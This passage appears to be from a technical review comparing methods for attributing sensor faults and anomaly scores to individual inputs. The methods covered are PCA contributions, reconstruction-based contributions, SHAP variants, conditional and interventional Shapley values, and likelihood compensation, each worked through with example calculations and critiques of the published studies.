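For small faults in a single sensor, RBC on the SPE was the most accurate method. For large faults, RBC and checking each sensor separately both reached 100% accuracy, while ordinary contributions did worse. RBC lost accuracy when the PCA model kept two or four components instead of three. When two sensors were faulty at once, checking each sensor separately worked better than any PCA method. The team therefore recommends detecting faults with PCA and then checking the sensors one by one, unless the engineer can give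 the components a clear physical meaning.

Fuentes-García and colleagues reached the same recommendation with simulated data, a simulated yeast fermentation and traffic records from a computer network. They altered one to three variables in a normal example until an alarm index reached twice its limit. They scored each method by dividing the average value it gave the altered variables by the average it gave the others. Checking each variable separately usually scored best. The main exception was data with about as many examples as variables, where contributions and RBC did better on the SPE. This test favours the separate check, because every anomaly was well above the alarm limit, and large faults are the easiest to see in a single reading. The score also measures how far the altered variables stand out on average, not how often one of them ranks first.

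Checking each sensor separately works in these simulations because the normal averages never change. But an aircraft's airspeed varies during flight, so a correct reading can be far from the average. Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2022), in *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, used recordings from 18 sensors on a small Tecnam P92 aircraft. They built their models from five flights and added a constant error to the airspeed reading in four others. The table shows how often each method ranked the airspeed sensor first. The last two columns use a version of PCA that includes the previous second of readings along with the current ones.

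| Airspeed error | Contributions, SPE | RBC, SPE | Contributions, *T*², with past second | RBC, *T*², with past second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 30% | 22% | 4% | 87% |
| 2 m/s | 29% | 65% | 11% | 99% |
| 3 m/s | 34% | 90% | 13% | 99.9% |

RBC improves steeply as the error grows, as the theorem suggests, while contributions hardly improve. For an error of 1 m/s, however, contributions to the SPE did better than RBC, so the guarantee for large faults does not extend to small ones.

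Only the airspeed sensor was faulty in these trials, so the flat 30% in the first column may just mean that the method picks airspeed that often even without a fault. Running it on the same flights with no fault would test this.

The team also improved accuracy by keeping a running score for each sensor, which rose whenever that sensor ranked first and fell whenever it did not. For an error of 0.75 m/s, this raised the accuracy of the best method from 67% to 94%. A sensor fault usually lasts, so the faulty sensor repeatedly ranks first, while mistakes are spread over the other sensors.

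### Comparisons with SHAP

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared SHAP with both contribution plots and RBC on plant or simulator data with known single-sensor faults. An earlier conference abstract, *Break trade relationship between detection and diagnosis performance*, compares SHAP with reconstruction-based diagnosis on two simulated chemical processes. It reports that SHAP isolates the faulty variables well and reduces smearing, but gives no diagnostic accuracy figures.

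The smearing study offers indirect evidence because it tested a third PCA method, which multiplies each sensor's residual by its reading. For the SPE, this product *x*_i*e*_i equals the baseline Shapley value with the average readings as the fixed point. On single faults, this method was more accurate than ordinary contributions but less accurate than RBC when the faults were small. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) derives a version of this Shapley value that allows for correlated sensors.

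Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, ran the largest comparison with known faults. Their data came from recorded attacks on two water plants in Singapore and from a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. Each of the 156 manipulations replaced the values of a known sensor or actuator (a device such as a valve or pump). Neural networks predicted the next readings, and the team compared eight attribution methods, including SHAP, with a ranking of the sensors by their prediction errors, which is the neural-network equivalent of a contribution plot.

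The error ranking performed poorly, although earlier studies of two and ten attacks had found it adequate. Attribution methods did better, but only when applied to data from the start of the manipulation. Real alarms often came much later, when the control system may already have responded to the false reading and caused real changes at healthy sensors. Small manipulations and those of on/off devices were the hardest to attribute. Combining several methods worked better than using any one of them alone. The eight methods did not include RBC.

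*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) also uses the Tennessee Eastman process, but compares SHAP only with Integrated Gradients. The team explained a neural network that recognises 20 types of process fault, and judged the explanations by their knowledge of the plant. The two methods mostly agreed. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water varied, both ranked the reactor temperature and the cooling-water valve highest. They disagreed when the composition of a feed stream varied. The team preferred SHAP there because the variables it ranked highest had moved further from normal, but simply measuring how far each variable had moved would probably do about as well by that standard. These faults also disturb many sensors at once, so there is no single changed input to find.

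Two theoretical studies from Lehigh University compare Shapley values with single-sensor checks directly. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8. Their anomaly score *v* is higher the less probable the readings are in normal operation, and they can calculate it for one sensor or for both. The Shapley values of the two sensors are

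$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(1)+v(1,2)-v(2)\bigr],\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[v(2)+v(1,2)-v(1)\bigr]$$

The team declared the first sensor faulty whenever its Shapley value exceeded a threshold. When only the second sensor was faulty, the probability of wrongly declaring the first faulty approached 1 as the fault grew. With a threshold on *v*(1) instead, this probability did not increase with the fault, because *v*(1) does not depend on the second sensor.

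This is smearing again, but it would not make Shapley values fail a one-variable test. Subtracting the two formulas gives *φ*₂ − *φ*₁ = *v*(2) − *v*(1), so Shapley values rank two sensors in the same order as checking each sensor separately does. When the second sensor has a large fault, the healthy sensor's score is about 47% of the faulty one's. As the fault grows, the healthy sensor's score eventually passes any fixed threshold, but it stays in second place. An engineer would find the fault by inspecting the top-ranked sensor, but would also replace a healthy sensor if they replaced every sensor above a threshold.

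Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, assume that the engineer knows what a fault looks like, and let *v* measure how much better a fault explains the readings than normal operation does. They prove that if the sensors are independent, thresholding the Shapley value gives exactly the same decisions as thresholding the single-sensor score, so the extra computation has no benefit.

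They then consider two correlated sensors, only the first of which can be faulty. They prove that the Shapley test makes fewer errors than the single-sensor test when the correlation is close to 1, and state that it makes more when the correlation is close to −1. Their simulations agree with both claims, but the second cannot be right. Reversing the sign of the second sensor's readings turns a correlation of −0.9 into 0.9 without changing the information in the data, so the two cases must have the same error rate. The proof treats a coefficient as positive even though it is negative when the correlation is negative. With the sign corrected, the Shapley test is better for any correlation other than zero. For a constant error of two standard deviations and a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9, it is wrong in about 1.5% of cases, compared with 16% for the single-sensor test.

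The second sensor helps here because it is known to be healthy and is correlated with the first, so its reading indicates what the first should read. In the 2025 simulation, the second sensor was faulty, and the same correlation made the first look suspicious.

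## Anomaly detectors: one altered feature

Many detectors newer than principal component analysis return a single anomaly score that an engineer cannot split up sensor by sensor. Several researchers have used Shapley values to divide this score among the inputs, and have tested the result by altering one input of a normal example. The reference setting is the normal example before the change, so it differs from trial to trial. The deviation is the rise in the score.

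### What the scores add up to

The detectors in these tests learn from normal data only. They give each new example *x* an anomaly score *e*(*x*), which is higher for more unusual examples. Some detectors estimate how probable the example is among normal data and use the negative logarithm of that probability as the score. Others compress the example, restore it and score it by the reconstruction error. For PCA, the squared prediction error measures this reconstruction error.

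Shapley attribution applies to an anomaly score as it does to any other output. If the background data are normal examples, the inputs' attributions add up to the example's anomaly score minus the average anomaly score for normal data. An input that is closer to its average than usual gets a negative attribution because it makes the example look more normal.

The sign therefore matters more than it did for part weights. For example, let *e* = (*x*₁² + *x*₂²)/2, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent inputs measured in standard deviations from their averages. With normal background data, SHAP gives each input a score of (*x*_i² − 1)/2. If *x*₁ changes from 0 to 1.2 while *x*₂ stays at 0, the scores are 0.22 and −0.5. An engineer who ignores the signs would pick *x*₂, even though it is at its average. Ranking the scores from highest to lowest correctly puts *x*₁ first.

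### Extreme values in car data

Takeishi tested Shapley values on the specifications of cars sold in 2004, such as price, engine size and weight. Takeishi fitted a PCA model with 8 components to 300 cars, each with 11 inputs. In each of 87 other cars, Takeishi replaced one input at a time with that input's highest value among the 87, which gave 957 trials. A second set of trials used the lowest value instead.

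Takeishi calculated Shapley values using a version of PCA that treats the inputs as normally distributed. This version has an exact formula for the distribution of the absent inputs given the present ones, so *v*(*S*) can be the expected reconstruction error given the inputs in *S*. Takeishi compared this method with ranking the inputs by their own reconstruction errors, as in an ordinary contribution plot.

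| Replacement value | Method | Changed input first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Reconstruction errors | 31.6% | 60.5% |
| Highest | Shapley values | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Lowest | Reconstruction errors | 27.1% | 47.1% |
| Lowest | Shapley values | 48.4% | 71.0% |

A constant ranking would score 9% and 27%. Shapley values were clearly better than the reconstruction errors, but they ranked the wrong input first in more than half of the trials. In one trial, Takeishi replaced a car's weight, and engine size had the largest reconstruction error, an example of smearing.

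Some of these trials have no right answer because they leave the car unchanged. Setting the price to the highest value has no effect on a car that already has that price, and every input has at least one such car. Keeping 8 of the 11 components also leaves only three directions for the residual, so changes to different inputs can produce similar residuals. Reconstruction-based contributions would have been a stronger comparison, but Takeishi did not test them.

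Takeishi also compared the two methods on ten datasets with real anomalies. In each dataset, the typical correlation between an input's Shapley value and its reconstruction error was between 0.76 and 0.98. Each correlation is calculated for one input across many examples, whereas a diagnosis compares the inputs within one example, so these correlations don't show that the two methods usually identify the same input as the cause.

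### Removing inputs by minimising the score

A year later, Takeishi and Kawahara gave up the conditional distribution. A detector learns how inputs vary together in normal data, and they doubted that this says anything reliable about the other inputs once one has an abnormal value. They instead let the absent inputs take whatever nearby values make the example look most normal:

$$v(S)=\min_{y}\;e(y)\quad\text{with}\quad y_S=x_S,\;\; y \text{ near } x$$

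If *v*(*S*) is still high, the inputs in *S* are anomalous by themselves, because no choice of values for the other inputs can make it low. For the squared prediction error with an unconstrained search, the credit an input gets when it is added last equals its reconstruction-based contribution. The Shapley value averages this with the credit the input gets when it is added earlier.

In the earlier three-sensor example, the first sensor reads 1 unit too high, but the contribution plot ranks the second sensor highest. Any single reading fits the normal pattern if the other two can vary, so *v* is 0 for each sensor alone. It is also 0 for the second and third together, because both read their averages. For the first and second, *v* is 0.165, for the first and third it is 0.036, and for all three it is 0.190. The Shapley values are 0.097, 0.079 and 0.014, which correctly rank the first sensor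 highest, by a small margin.

In one situation the changed input can never lose. For any two inputs *j* and *k*, the difference between their Shapley values is

$$\phi_j-\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j,k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S\cup\{k\})\bigr]$$

If *j* is the changed input and the reference setting has the lowest anomaly score of any point, then no other input *k* can outrank *j*, whatever the detector. Whenever *j* is absent, the search can put it back to its reference value, so *v*(*S* ∪ {*k*}) is the lowest possible score and *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) cannot be lower. Ties remain possible, as with reconstruction-based contributions.

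Real tests do not meet these conditions exactly. A normal example is rarely the most normal point, and the method that Takeishi and Kawahara tested takes two shortcuts. It penalizes moving the absent inputs instead of limiting how far they may move. It also searches only once for each input and once for the empty set, then averages the results to estimate those for larger sets. On one dataset with nine inputs, averaging cut the time per example from 398 to 15 seconds, while the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.81 to 0.77.

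### Six datasets and four detectors

The team took normal examples from six public datasets and shifted one input up or down by one to two standard deviations. In Lympho, where every input is 0 or 1, they flipped one input instead. In the 2020 version of the study, they ran 100 trials for each combination of dataset and detector. A revised version, *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores*, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023 with new results.

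The four detectors were a Gaussian mixture model, which estimates probability; a variational autoencoder (a neural network that compresses and restores its input) with each of two anomaly scores; and DAGMM, which combines a mixture model with an autoencoder. The table gives the revised version's mean reciprocal ranks for the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Kernel SHAP is a version of SHAP that samples sets of inputs and fits the scores by regression. Its background was eight cluster centres of the normal data or, in the "neighbours" column, the eight normal examples most similar to the altered one.

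| Dataset | Inputs | Constant ranking | Each input's own error | Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP, neighbours | Minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 6 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| BreastW | 9 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| U2R | 10 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Lympho | 59 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Musk | 166 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
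| Arrhythmia | 274 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Kernel SHAP's score depended heavily on the background. On U2R, a dataset of network intrusions, using similar examples as the background instead of cluster centres raised the score from 0.36, barely better than a constant ranking, to 0.91. The earlier analysis of offsets predicts this, because an unchanged input has nearly the same value in similar examples and so gets only a small offset.

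For this detector, using each input's own error worked about as well as the minimisation method and took far less computing. Minimisation had a clearer advantage with the Gaussian mixture model, where the simple alternative is to check how improbable each input's value is by itself. On Musk, that check scored 0.08, against 0.97 for minimisation. Musk has 166 inputs, so some unchanged input will usually be further from its average than one that has moved by one or two standard deviations.

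Some of the changes make the altered value look more normal. If an input was 1.5 standard deviations below its average, raising it by that amount brings it to the average. For a normally distributed input, about 23% of the shifts in this test bring it closer to its average. Then only its relation to the other inputs can reveal the change, and in some trials the anomaly score may not rise. Takeishi and Kawahara call the anomalies obvious because the detectors found them easily, but the changed input can be hard to find in a single list of values.

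DAGMM was the hardest detector to explain. The minimisation method scored between 0.17 and 0.71 with it, and Takeishi and Kawahara suspect that strong interactions are why. Integrated Gradients did worse than a constant ranking on several datasets. On U2R it never ranked the changed input in the top three, and it scored 0.11, where the lowest possible score with ten inputs is 0.10, so it must have ranked the changed input last or nearly last in most trials.

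Reliably ranking the changed input last is a different failure from giving a constant answer, because the method has detected the change but given it the wrong sign. This test ranks inputs from the highest score to the lowest, so the changed input probably had a large negative score, and ranking by absolute value might have put it first. The example with *x*₁ = 1.2 had the opposite result, so neither convention works for every method. Top-1 accuracy can't distinguish these last-place rankings from second-place ones, because it is zero in both cases.

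### Kernel SHAP on the Lympho data

In the 2020 version, kernel SHAP had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.09 on Lympho with three of the four detectors, and ranked the changed input first in 2% of trials. A constant ranking would score 0.08 and 1.7%, as would a random ranking and many rankings that vary between trials for reasons unrelated to the change. The scores are therefore consistent with kernel SHAP naming the same input every time, but they don't show that it did.

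The other results are mixed. Kernel SHAP scored 0.78 with the Gaussian mixture model in the 2020 version, so the dataset itself did not prevent it from working. When the team altered three inputs at once, they measured how often a changed input outranked an unchanged one, counting a tie as half. A constant ranking would average 0.50 on this measure. Kernel SHAP scored 0.69 on Lympho, which suggests that it did respond to the changes.

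In the revised version, however, the mean reciprocal rank is 0.08 with all four detectors, and the measure for two or three changed inputs is 0.50 in every case. Choosing similar examples as the background gave the same figures. Kernel SHAP would produce such uniform results if it gave every input the same score and the program's tie-breaking set the order. It may also have given the inputs different scores but always ranked them in the same order. Neither version includes the individual rankings that would settle the question, and Takeishi and Kawahara consider the analysis of failures beyond the scope of their study.

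Lympho also has an ambiguity that affects every method. The original data describe each patient by 18 categories, and the team turned each category into several columns, exactly one of which is 1. Flipping a 0 to 1 leaves two 1s for the same category. Setting either back to 0 gives a valid record, so the only evidence of which 1 is wrong comes from the other columns or from how common each value is. The minimisation method still scored 0.87 with the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

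### A substitute answer for real anomalies

Takeishi and Kawahara also wanted to test the methods on real anomalies, where nobody knows which input caused the anomaly. For the revised version, they trained a classifier on both normal and anomalous examples and explained it with kernel SHAP. They treated the input with the largest score as the right answer only if its score was at least twice the next largest.

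On Thyroid, the minimisation method agreed well with this answer, scoring a mean reciprocal rank of 0.91 for the Gaussian mixture model. On Musk it scored 0.04, close to the score of a constant ranking, although it had scored 0.97 when the team altered one input. The low score may mean that success with one altered input does not extend to real anomalies, which can differ from normal data in many inputs at once. It may equally mean that the classifier relies on a different input from the detector, or that kernel SHAP explained the classifier badly.

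### Ranking a sensor and flagging it

All the results so far concern rankings, but Blum and colleagues compared each sensor's score with a threshold. They defined the anomaly score for a set of sensors as the negative logarithm of the probability density of the sensors' readings under normal operation.

As in Fang and Blum's later study, Shapley values bring no benefit if the sensors are independent. The density of several independent readings is the product of their separate densities, so its logarithm is a sum. Whichever sensors joined earlier, sensor *i* always adds the same amount:

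$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=v(i),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \phi_i=v(i)$$

In simulations with 20 million pairs of readings, thresholds on the Shapley value and on the single-sensor score had the same error rates to every printed digit. Blum and colleagues extend the proof to any classifier whose score is a sum of separate scores for its inputs. An engineer with such a classifier can skip the Shapley calculation, which takes roughly twice as much computation with each added sensor.

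With a correlation of 0.8 between two sensors, as described earlier, a fault in the second sensor made the threshold test flag the healthy first one with a probability that approached 1. The Shapley values show why. Measure both readings in standard deviations from their means, let *r* be the correlation, and leave out constants. Then

$$v(1)=\frac{x_1^2}{2},\qquad v(2)=\frac{x_2^2}{2},\qquad v(1,2)=\frac{x_1^2-2r\,x_1x_2+x_2^2}{2(1-r^2)}$$

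Suppose the first sensor reads its mean and the second is *h* too high, so *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = *h*. Putting these values into the formula for two players gives

$$\phi_1=\frac{h^2}{4}\cdot\frac{r^2}{1-r^2},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{h^2}{4}\cdot\frac{2-r^2}{1-r^2},\qquad \frac{\phi_1}{\phi_2}=\frac{r^2}{2-r^2}$$

For *r* = 0.8 the ratio is 0.64/1.36, which is the 47% mentioned earlier. It is below 1 for any correlation short of perfect, so the faulty sensor always ranks first here. But both scores grow with the square of the fault, so a large enough fault takes both past any fixed threshold. (The constants add the same amount to both scores, so they do not change the ranking, and they matter less as the fault grows.)

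Rearranging the formula for general readings makes the reason clearer:

$$\phi_1=\frac14\left[x_1^2+\frac{(x_1-r\,x_2)^2}{1-r^2}\right]$$

Half of the first sensor's score depends on how far its reading is from its own mean, and half on how far it is from the value predicted from the second sensor's reading. When the second sensor is faulty, that prediction is wrong, so the first sensor looks anomalous even though it is healthy.

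In practice the healthy sensor will not read exactly its mean. The faulty sensor ranks first whenever its reading is further from its mean than the healthy sensor's reading is from its own, because *φ*₂ − *φ*₁ = *v*(2) − *v*(1). The table gives the resulting probabilities for *r* = 0.8. The threshold is set so that sensor 1's Shapley value exceeds it 5% of the time when both sensors are healthy.

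| Fault in the second sensor (standard deviations) | Second sensor ranks first | First sensor wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 68% | 16% |
| 2 | 85% | 60% |
| 3 | 94% | 96% |
| 5 | over 99% | over 99% |

A larger fault improves the ranking but makes the threshold test worse. At five standard deviations, the faulty sensor almost certainly ranks first, but the test almost certainly flags the healthy sensor too. With a single-sensor threshold, the healthy sensor's false-alarm rate would stay at 5% whatever the size of the fault.

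An engineer can replace the top-ranked sensor, then recalculate the scores before replacing any others. The healthy sensor's score should fall, because the second sensor now predicts its reading correctly.

### Should absent inputs follow the present ones?

Takeishi's first method drew the absent inputs from their distribution given the present ones, which the usual SHAP software does not do. Researchers call Takeishi's approach conditional and the software's approach interventional, and have argued since 2019 about which is right.

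Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version. They distinguish the properties of a real object from the numbers fed into a model. The properties may cause each other or share a cause, but changing one of the numbers does not change the others. To find out what the model does with some inputs, one should therefore set those inputs and draw the others from their usual joint distribution. Lundberg and Lee had presented this calculation as an approximation to the conditional version, but Janzing and colleagues argue that it is the right definition.

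Their example is the model *f* = *x*₁, with two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and always equal in the data. At the point (1, 1), the output exceeds its average by 1/2. The interventional version attributes all of this to *x*₁. The conditional version attributes 1/4 to each input, even though the model doesn't use *x*₂, because *x*₁ can be inferred from *x*₂.

They also ran numerical tests on linear models, using simulated data and recordings from smartphone sensors, and the interventional version had much smaller errors. These tests add little to the argument, because the right answer for each input was its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. The conditional version was therefore bound to have larger errors whenever the inputs were correlated.

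A one-variable test gives an answer that does not depend on either definition. Let *f* = *a* − 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8, and let the reference setting be (0, 0).

| Changed input | Deviation | Interventional, *a* | Interventional, *b* | Conditional, *a* | Conditional, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
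| *b*, from 0 to 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

The conditional version ranks *b* first in both trials because *b* stayed low when it would normally have risen. In the data, when *a* is 1, *b* averages 0.8, so the output averages −0.6. Learning that *a* is 1 lowers the expected output, and learning that *b* is still 0 raises it from −0.6 to 1. This ranking is informative about the data, but it would direct an operator who changed only *a* to the wrong input.

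If the reference setting is off-centre, the conditional version can even rank an unused input first. Suppose *f* = *a*, the correlation is still 0.8, and *b* stays at 2. When *a* changes from 0 to 0.5, the conditional scores are −0.3 for *a* and 0.8 for *b*. The interventional version always gives an unused input zero, but its offsets can still make it pick the wrong input from those the model uses.

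### Purpose, causes and anomaly scores

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the purpose. They support the interventional version with the example of a bank customer who wants to know how to get a loan. They trained a model to predict default on loans from the LendingClub platform, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and set the highest-ranked inputs to their means one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They explain that the formula implies this result, because in a linear model an input's interventional score equals the change from setting that input to its mean. The interventional version was therefore almost certain to do well on this test, which is close to the reset difference.

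Chen and colleagues support the conditional version with the example of searching for genes that affect how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to put weight on one gene from a correlated group and none on the rest, so the interventional version gives the rest no credit. The conditional version spreads the credit and recovered more of the 40 genes. But the biologist in this example uses the model only to learn about the cells. Chen and colleagues also tried a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes, and with it the interventional version reflected the correlations better too.

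The conditional version can help find hidden dependence. In another of their examples, a model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict whether a person will die within five years. Body mass index is not an input, but the conditional version gives it a score because it is correlated with the inputs. In the same way, an auditor could notice that a model indirectly relies on a characteristic its developers left out on purpose.

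*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes that when an input is set, the absent inputs should change only if it affects them. For a linear model with two inputs, the result equals the interventional version if the inputs are correlated because of a common cause, and the conditional version if each affects the other. In the trial of *f* = *a* − 2*b* where *a* changes, a common cause would give *a* a score of 1 and *b* a score of 0. If *a* drives *b*, the scores are 0.2 and 0.8, as in the conditional version. The higher score for *b* makes sense for a physical system, where something must have stopped *b* from rising. In a one-variable test, *a* is still the right answer because the experimenter held *b* fixed.

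*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy", and places several earlier researchers on the opposite side from where Chen and colleagues had placed them.

The interventional version suits one-variable tests on ordinary predictions, but anomaly scores are less simple. Takeishi objected to independent draws because detectors rely on correlations, and mixing values from different examples breaks them. If the anomaly score in the two-sensor example is *v*(1, 2) without its constants, normal pairs of readings have an average score of 1, but pairs put together from unrelated examples average 2.8, so the mixtures look anomalous.

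These distortions happen to cancel when both sensors have the same variance. Suppose the second sensor is three standard deviations too high and the first reads its mean. The anomaly score is 12.5, which leaves 11.5 above the normal average to divide:

| Absent readings | First sensor (healthy) | Second sensor (faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Interventional | −0.5 | 12.0 |

Both versions rank the faulty sensor first. They always rank these two sensors in the same order, because in both the difference between the scores is a positive number times *x*₂² − *x*₁². Minimising over the absent readings gives the conditional scores again, apart from a constant, so Takeishi and Kawahara's change of method would not change the ranking here either.

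The healthy sensor's conditional score grows with the square of the fault, while its interventional score stays at −0.5 as long as the sensor reads exactly its mean. Otherwise, the interventional score contains a term proportional to −*x*₁*x*₂, which grows with the fault and is positive half of the time. The probability of wrongly flagging the healthy sensor then approaches 50% for very large faults, compared with 100% for the conditional version.

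## When the cause is not a change in the model's inputs

Every test so far was about a number that a model or detector calculates from its inputs, but operators are often worried about a measurement. When the cause is outside the inputs, like the new batch of plastic mentioned earlier, the only sign of trouble is the gap between prediction and measurement, so the deviation here is *f*(*x*) − *y*, where *y* is the measured outcome.

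### The measurement cancels out

One could simply run SHAP on the gap instead of the prediction. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, prove that this makes no difference. The measurement is a fixed number, so subtracting it lowers every *v*(*S*) by *y*. SHAP uses only differences between these values, and *y* cancels from each of them:

$$\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-y\bigr]-\bigl[v(S)-y\bigr]=v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)$$

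A normal part and a faulty part made with the same settings therefore get the same explanation. Idé and Abe call such methods deviation-agnostic and prove that Integrated Gradients and LIME are too. A constant does not change the slopes that Integrated Gradients adds up, and it only shifts the intercept of LIME's linear model. Treating *y* as another input does not help SHAP either. The gap is additive in *x* and *y*, so *y* gets a score for its own distance from average and the other scores stay the same.

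Explaining the squared error is different, because squaring multiplies *y* by the prediction. The Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of their Shapley values, so

$$\phi_j\bigl[(f-y)^2\bigr]=\phi_j\bigl[f^2\bigr]-2y\,\phi_j\bigl[f\bigr]$$

This example again uses *f* = 4*a* + *b*, with all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1 as background data. For a part with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the model predicts 4. The table gives the scores of *a* and *b*, in that order, for a measurement that agrees with the prediction and one that does not.

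| Measurement | SHAP on *f* − *y* | SHAP on (*f* − *y*)² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 0 | −26.7, −0.7 |
| 0 | 4, 0 | 5.3, −0.7 |

With the squared error, the score of *a* changes sign. In the first row, *a* = 1 brings the prediction close to the measurement, and in the second it moves the prediction away.

But this does not help with the new batch of plastic. If *a* and *b* are both at their reference value of 0, the SHAP scores of the prediction are zero, so the term containing *y* disappears. The scores for the squared error are then −10.7 and −0.7 whatever the part weighs.

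### Shifting the inputs until the measurement fits

Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, proposed to ask how far each input would have to move for the measurement to look normal. They assume that measurements scatter around the prediction in a normal distribution. They estimate its variance σ² from the model's errors on other examples, giving more weight to similar ones. Then they look for the shift *δ* that minimises

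$$\frac{\bigl[y-f(x+\delta)\bigr]^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\delta_i^2+\nu\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

The first term measures how badly the measurement fits the prediction at the shifted inputs. The second penalises large shifts, and the third sets small ones to exactly zero, so the explanation includes only a few inputs. The analyst chooses the weights *λ* and *ν*.

The search starts with almost no shift in the inputs. At each step, the program estimates the model's slope in each input from its outputs at nearby points, and moves the inputs to bring the prediction closer to the measurement. It then pulls every shift towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero any shift that would cross it. It repeats this until the shifts settle, and the final shift of each input is its score. The method needs only the model's outputs, not its training data.

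Idé and colleagues tested SHAP, LIME and their own method on a function of two inputs shaped like a Mexican hat, with a peak at the origin and a shallow trough around it. They compared measurements of 0.2 and 0 at the point (1, 0), where the function's value is about 0.10. SHAP, with background data spread evenly between −4 and 4 in both inputs, gave the same scores for both measurements, and so did LIME. Their own method distinguished the two. If we ignore the small penalty, *x*₁ has to move by −0.34 for the function to equal 0.2, and by +0.41 for it to equal 0.

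They also applied the method to an office building in India, where a commercial model predicted electricity use from 12 inputs describing the weather and the time. In a month of hourly data, consumption was far from the prediction on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. The team calculated each day's shift from that day's 24 measurements. Around Thursday 19 October, the largest shifts were in the time of day and the inputs that mark Saturdays and Sundays. The 19th was a national holiday, and the model had no input for holidays.

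The true cause was therefore missing from the inputs, and the method picked out the best substitutes among them. Someone still had to work out that a Thursday that looked like a weekend was a holiday. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one building, and there is no accuracy figure because nobody had set up the anomalies in advance.

### The constant answer again

The shifts can rank the wrong input first, even in a linear model. Suppose *f* = 4*a* + *b*, both inputs read 0, and the measurement is 1. With almost no penalty, the best shifts are 4/17 for *a* and 1/17 for *b*. For a measurement of −3, they are −12/17 and −3/17. The sizes always have the ratio 4 to 1, so *a* always ranks first, even if the deviation occurred because *b* was actually 1 and its sensor read 0. The third term of the formula may set the shift of *b* to zero but cannot reverse the order.

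Idé's method therefore fails in the same way as the ICE spread does in any linear model, by always ranking the inputs in the same order. The measurement affects the sign and size of the shifts but not their ranking. No method could do better from the same information, because a shift in either input can explain the deviation by itself. The three flow meters at a junction posed the same problem, and reconstruction-based contributions gave a tie. Idé's method breaks the tie by choosing the smallest overall shift, on the assumption that smaller faults are more likely.

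Curved models can produce different rankings, but the slope still has a large effect on them. Idé and Abe compared the sizes of their scores with those of LIME for the five largest outliers in each of three datasets. LIME estimates the slope and ignores the measurement. The average rank correlation was 0.93 for California house prices, 0.78 for diabetes progression and 0.59 for Boston house prices.

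The measurement itself can also be wrong. If the scale is faulty, the method will still shift the inputs to fit the wrong weight. Idé and Abe acknowledge that the problem has no good answer when the error is far outside the assumed scatter. In *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023), they calculate a probability distribution for each shift, which shows how uncertain the shift is, but the missing cause is still not among the inputs.

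### Changed inputs or a changed mechanism

One light part gives little information about new plastic, but a week of light parts gives enough data to fit a second model. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) compares two states, such as production with the old plastic and with the new. In the first state, a mechanism *f*⁽¹⁾ turns the inputs *x*⁽¹⁾ into the output. In the second, the mechanism *f*⁽²⁾ and the inputs *x*⁽²⁾ may both be different. The change to explain is the difference in output, *f*⁽²⁾(*x*⁽²⁾) − *f*⁽¹⁾(*x*⁽¹⁾).

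Their solution is baseline Shapley with the first state as the reference and the mechanism as an extra player. If the inputs change together as a single player, the mechanism's share is

$$\pi(f)=\tfrac12\bigl[f^{(2)}(x^{(1)})-f^{(1)}(x^{(1)})\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[f^{(2)}(x^{(2)})-f^{(1)}(x^{(2)})\bigr]$$

Budhathoki and colleagues require the scores to satisfy two axioms. Under the dummy axiom, anything that stayed the same gets a score of zero, and under completeness, the scores add up to the whole change.

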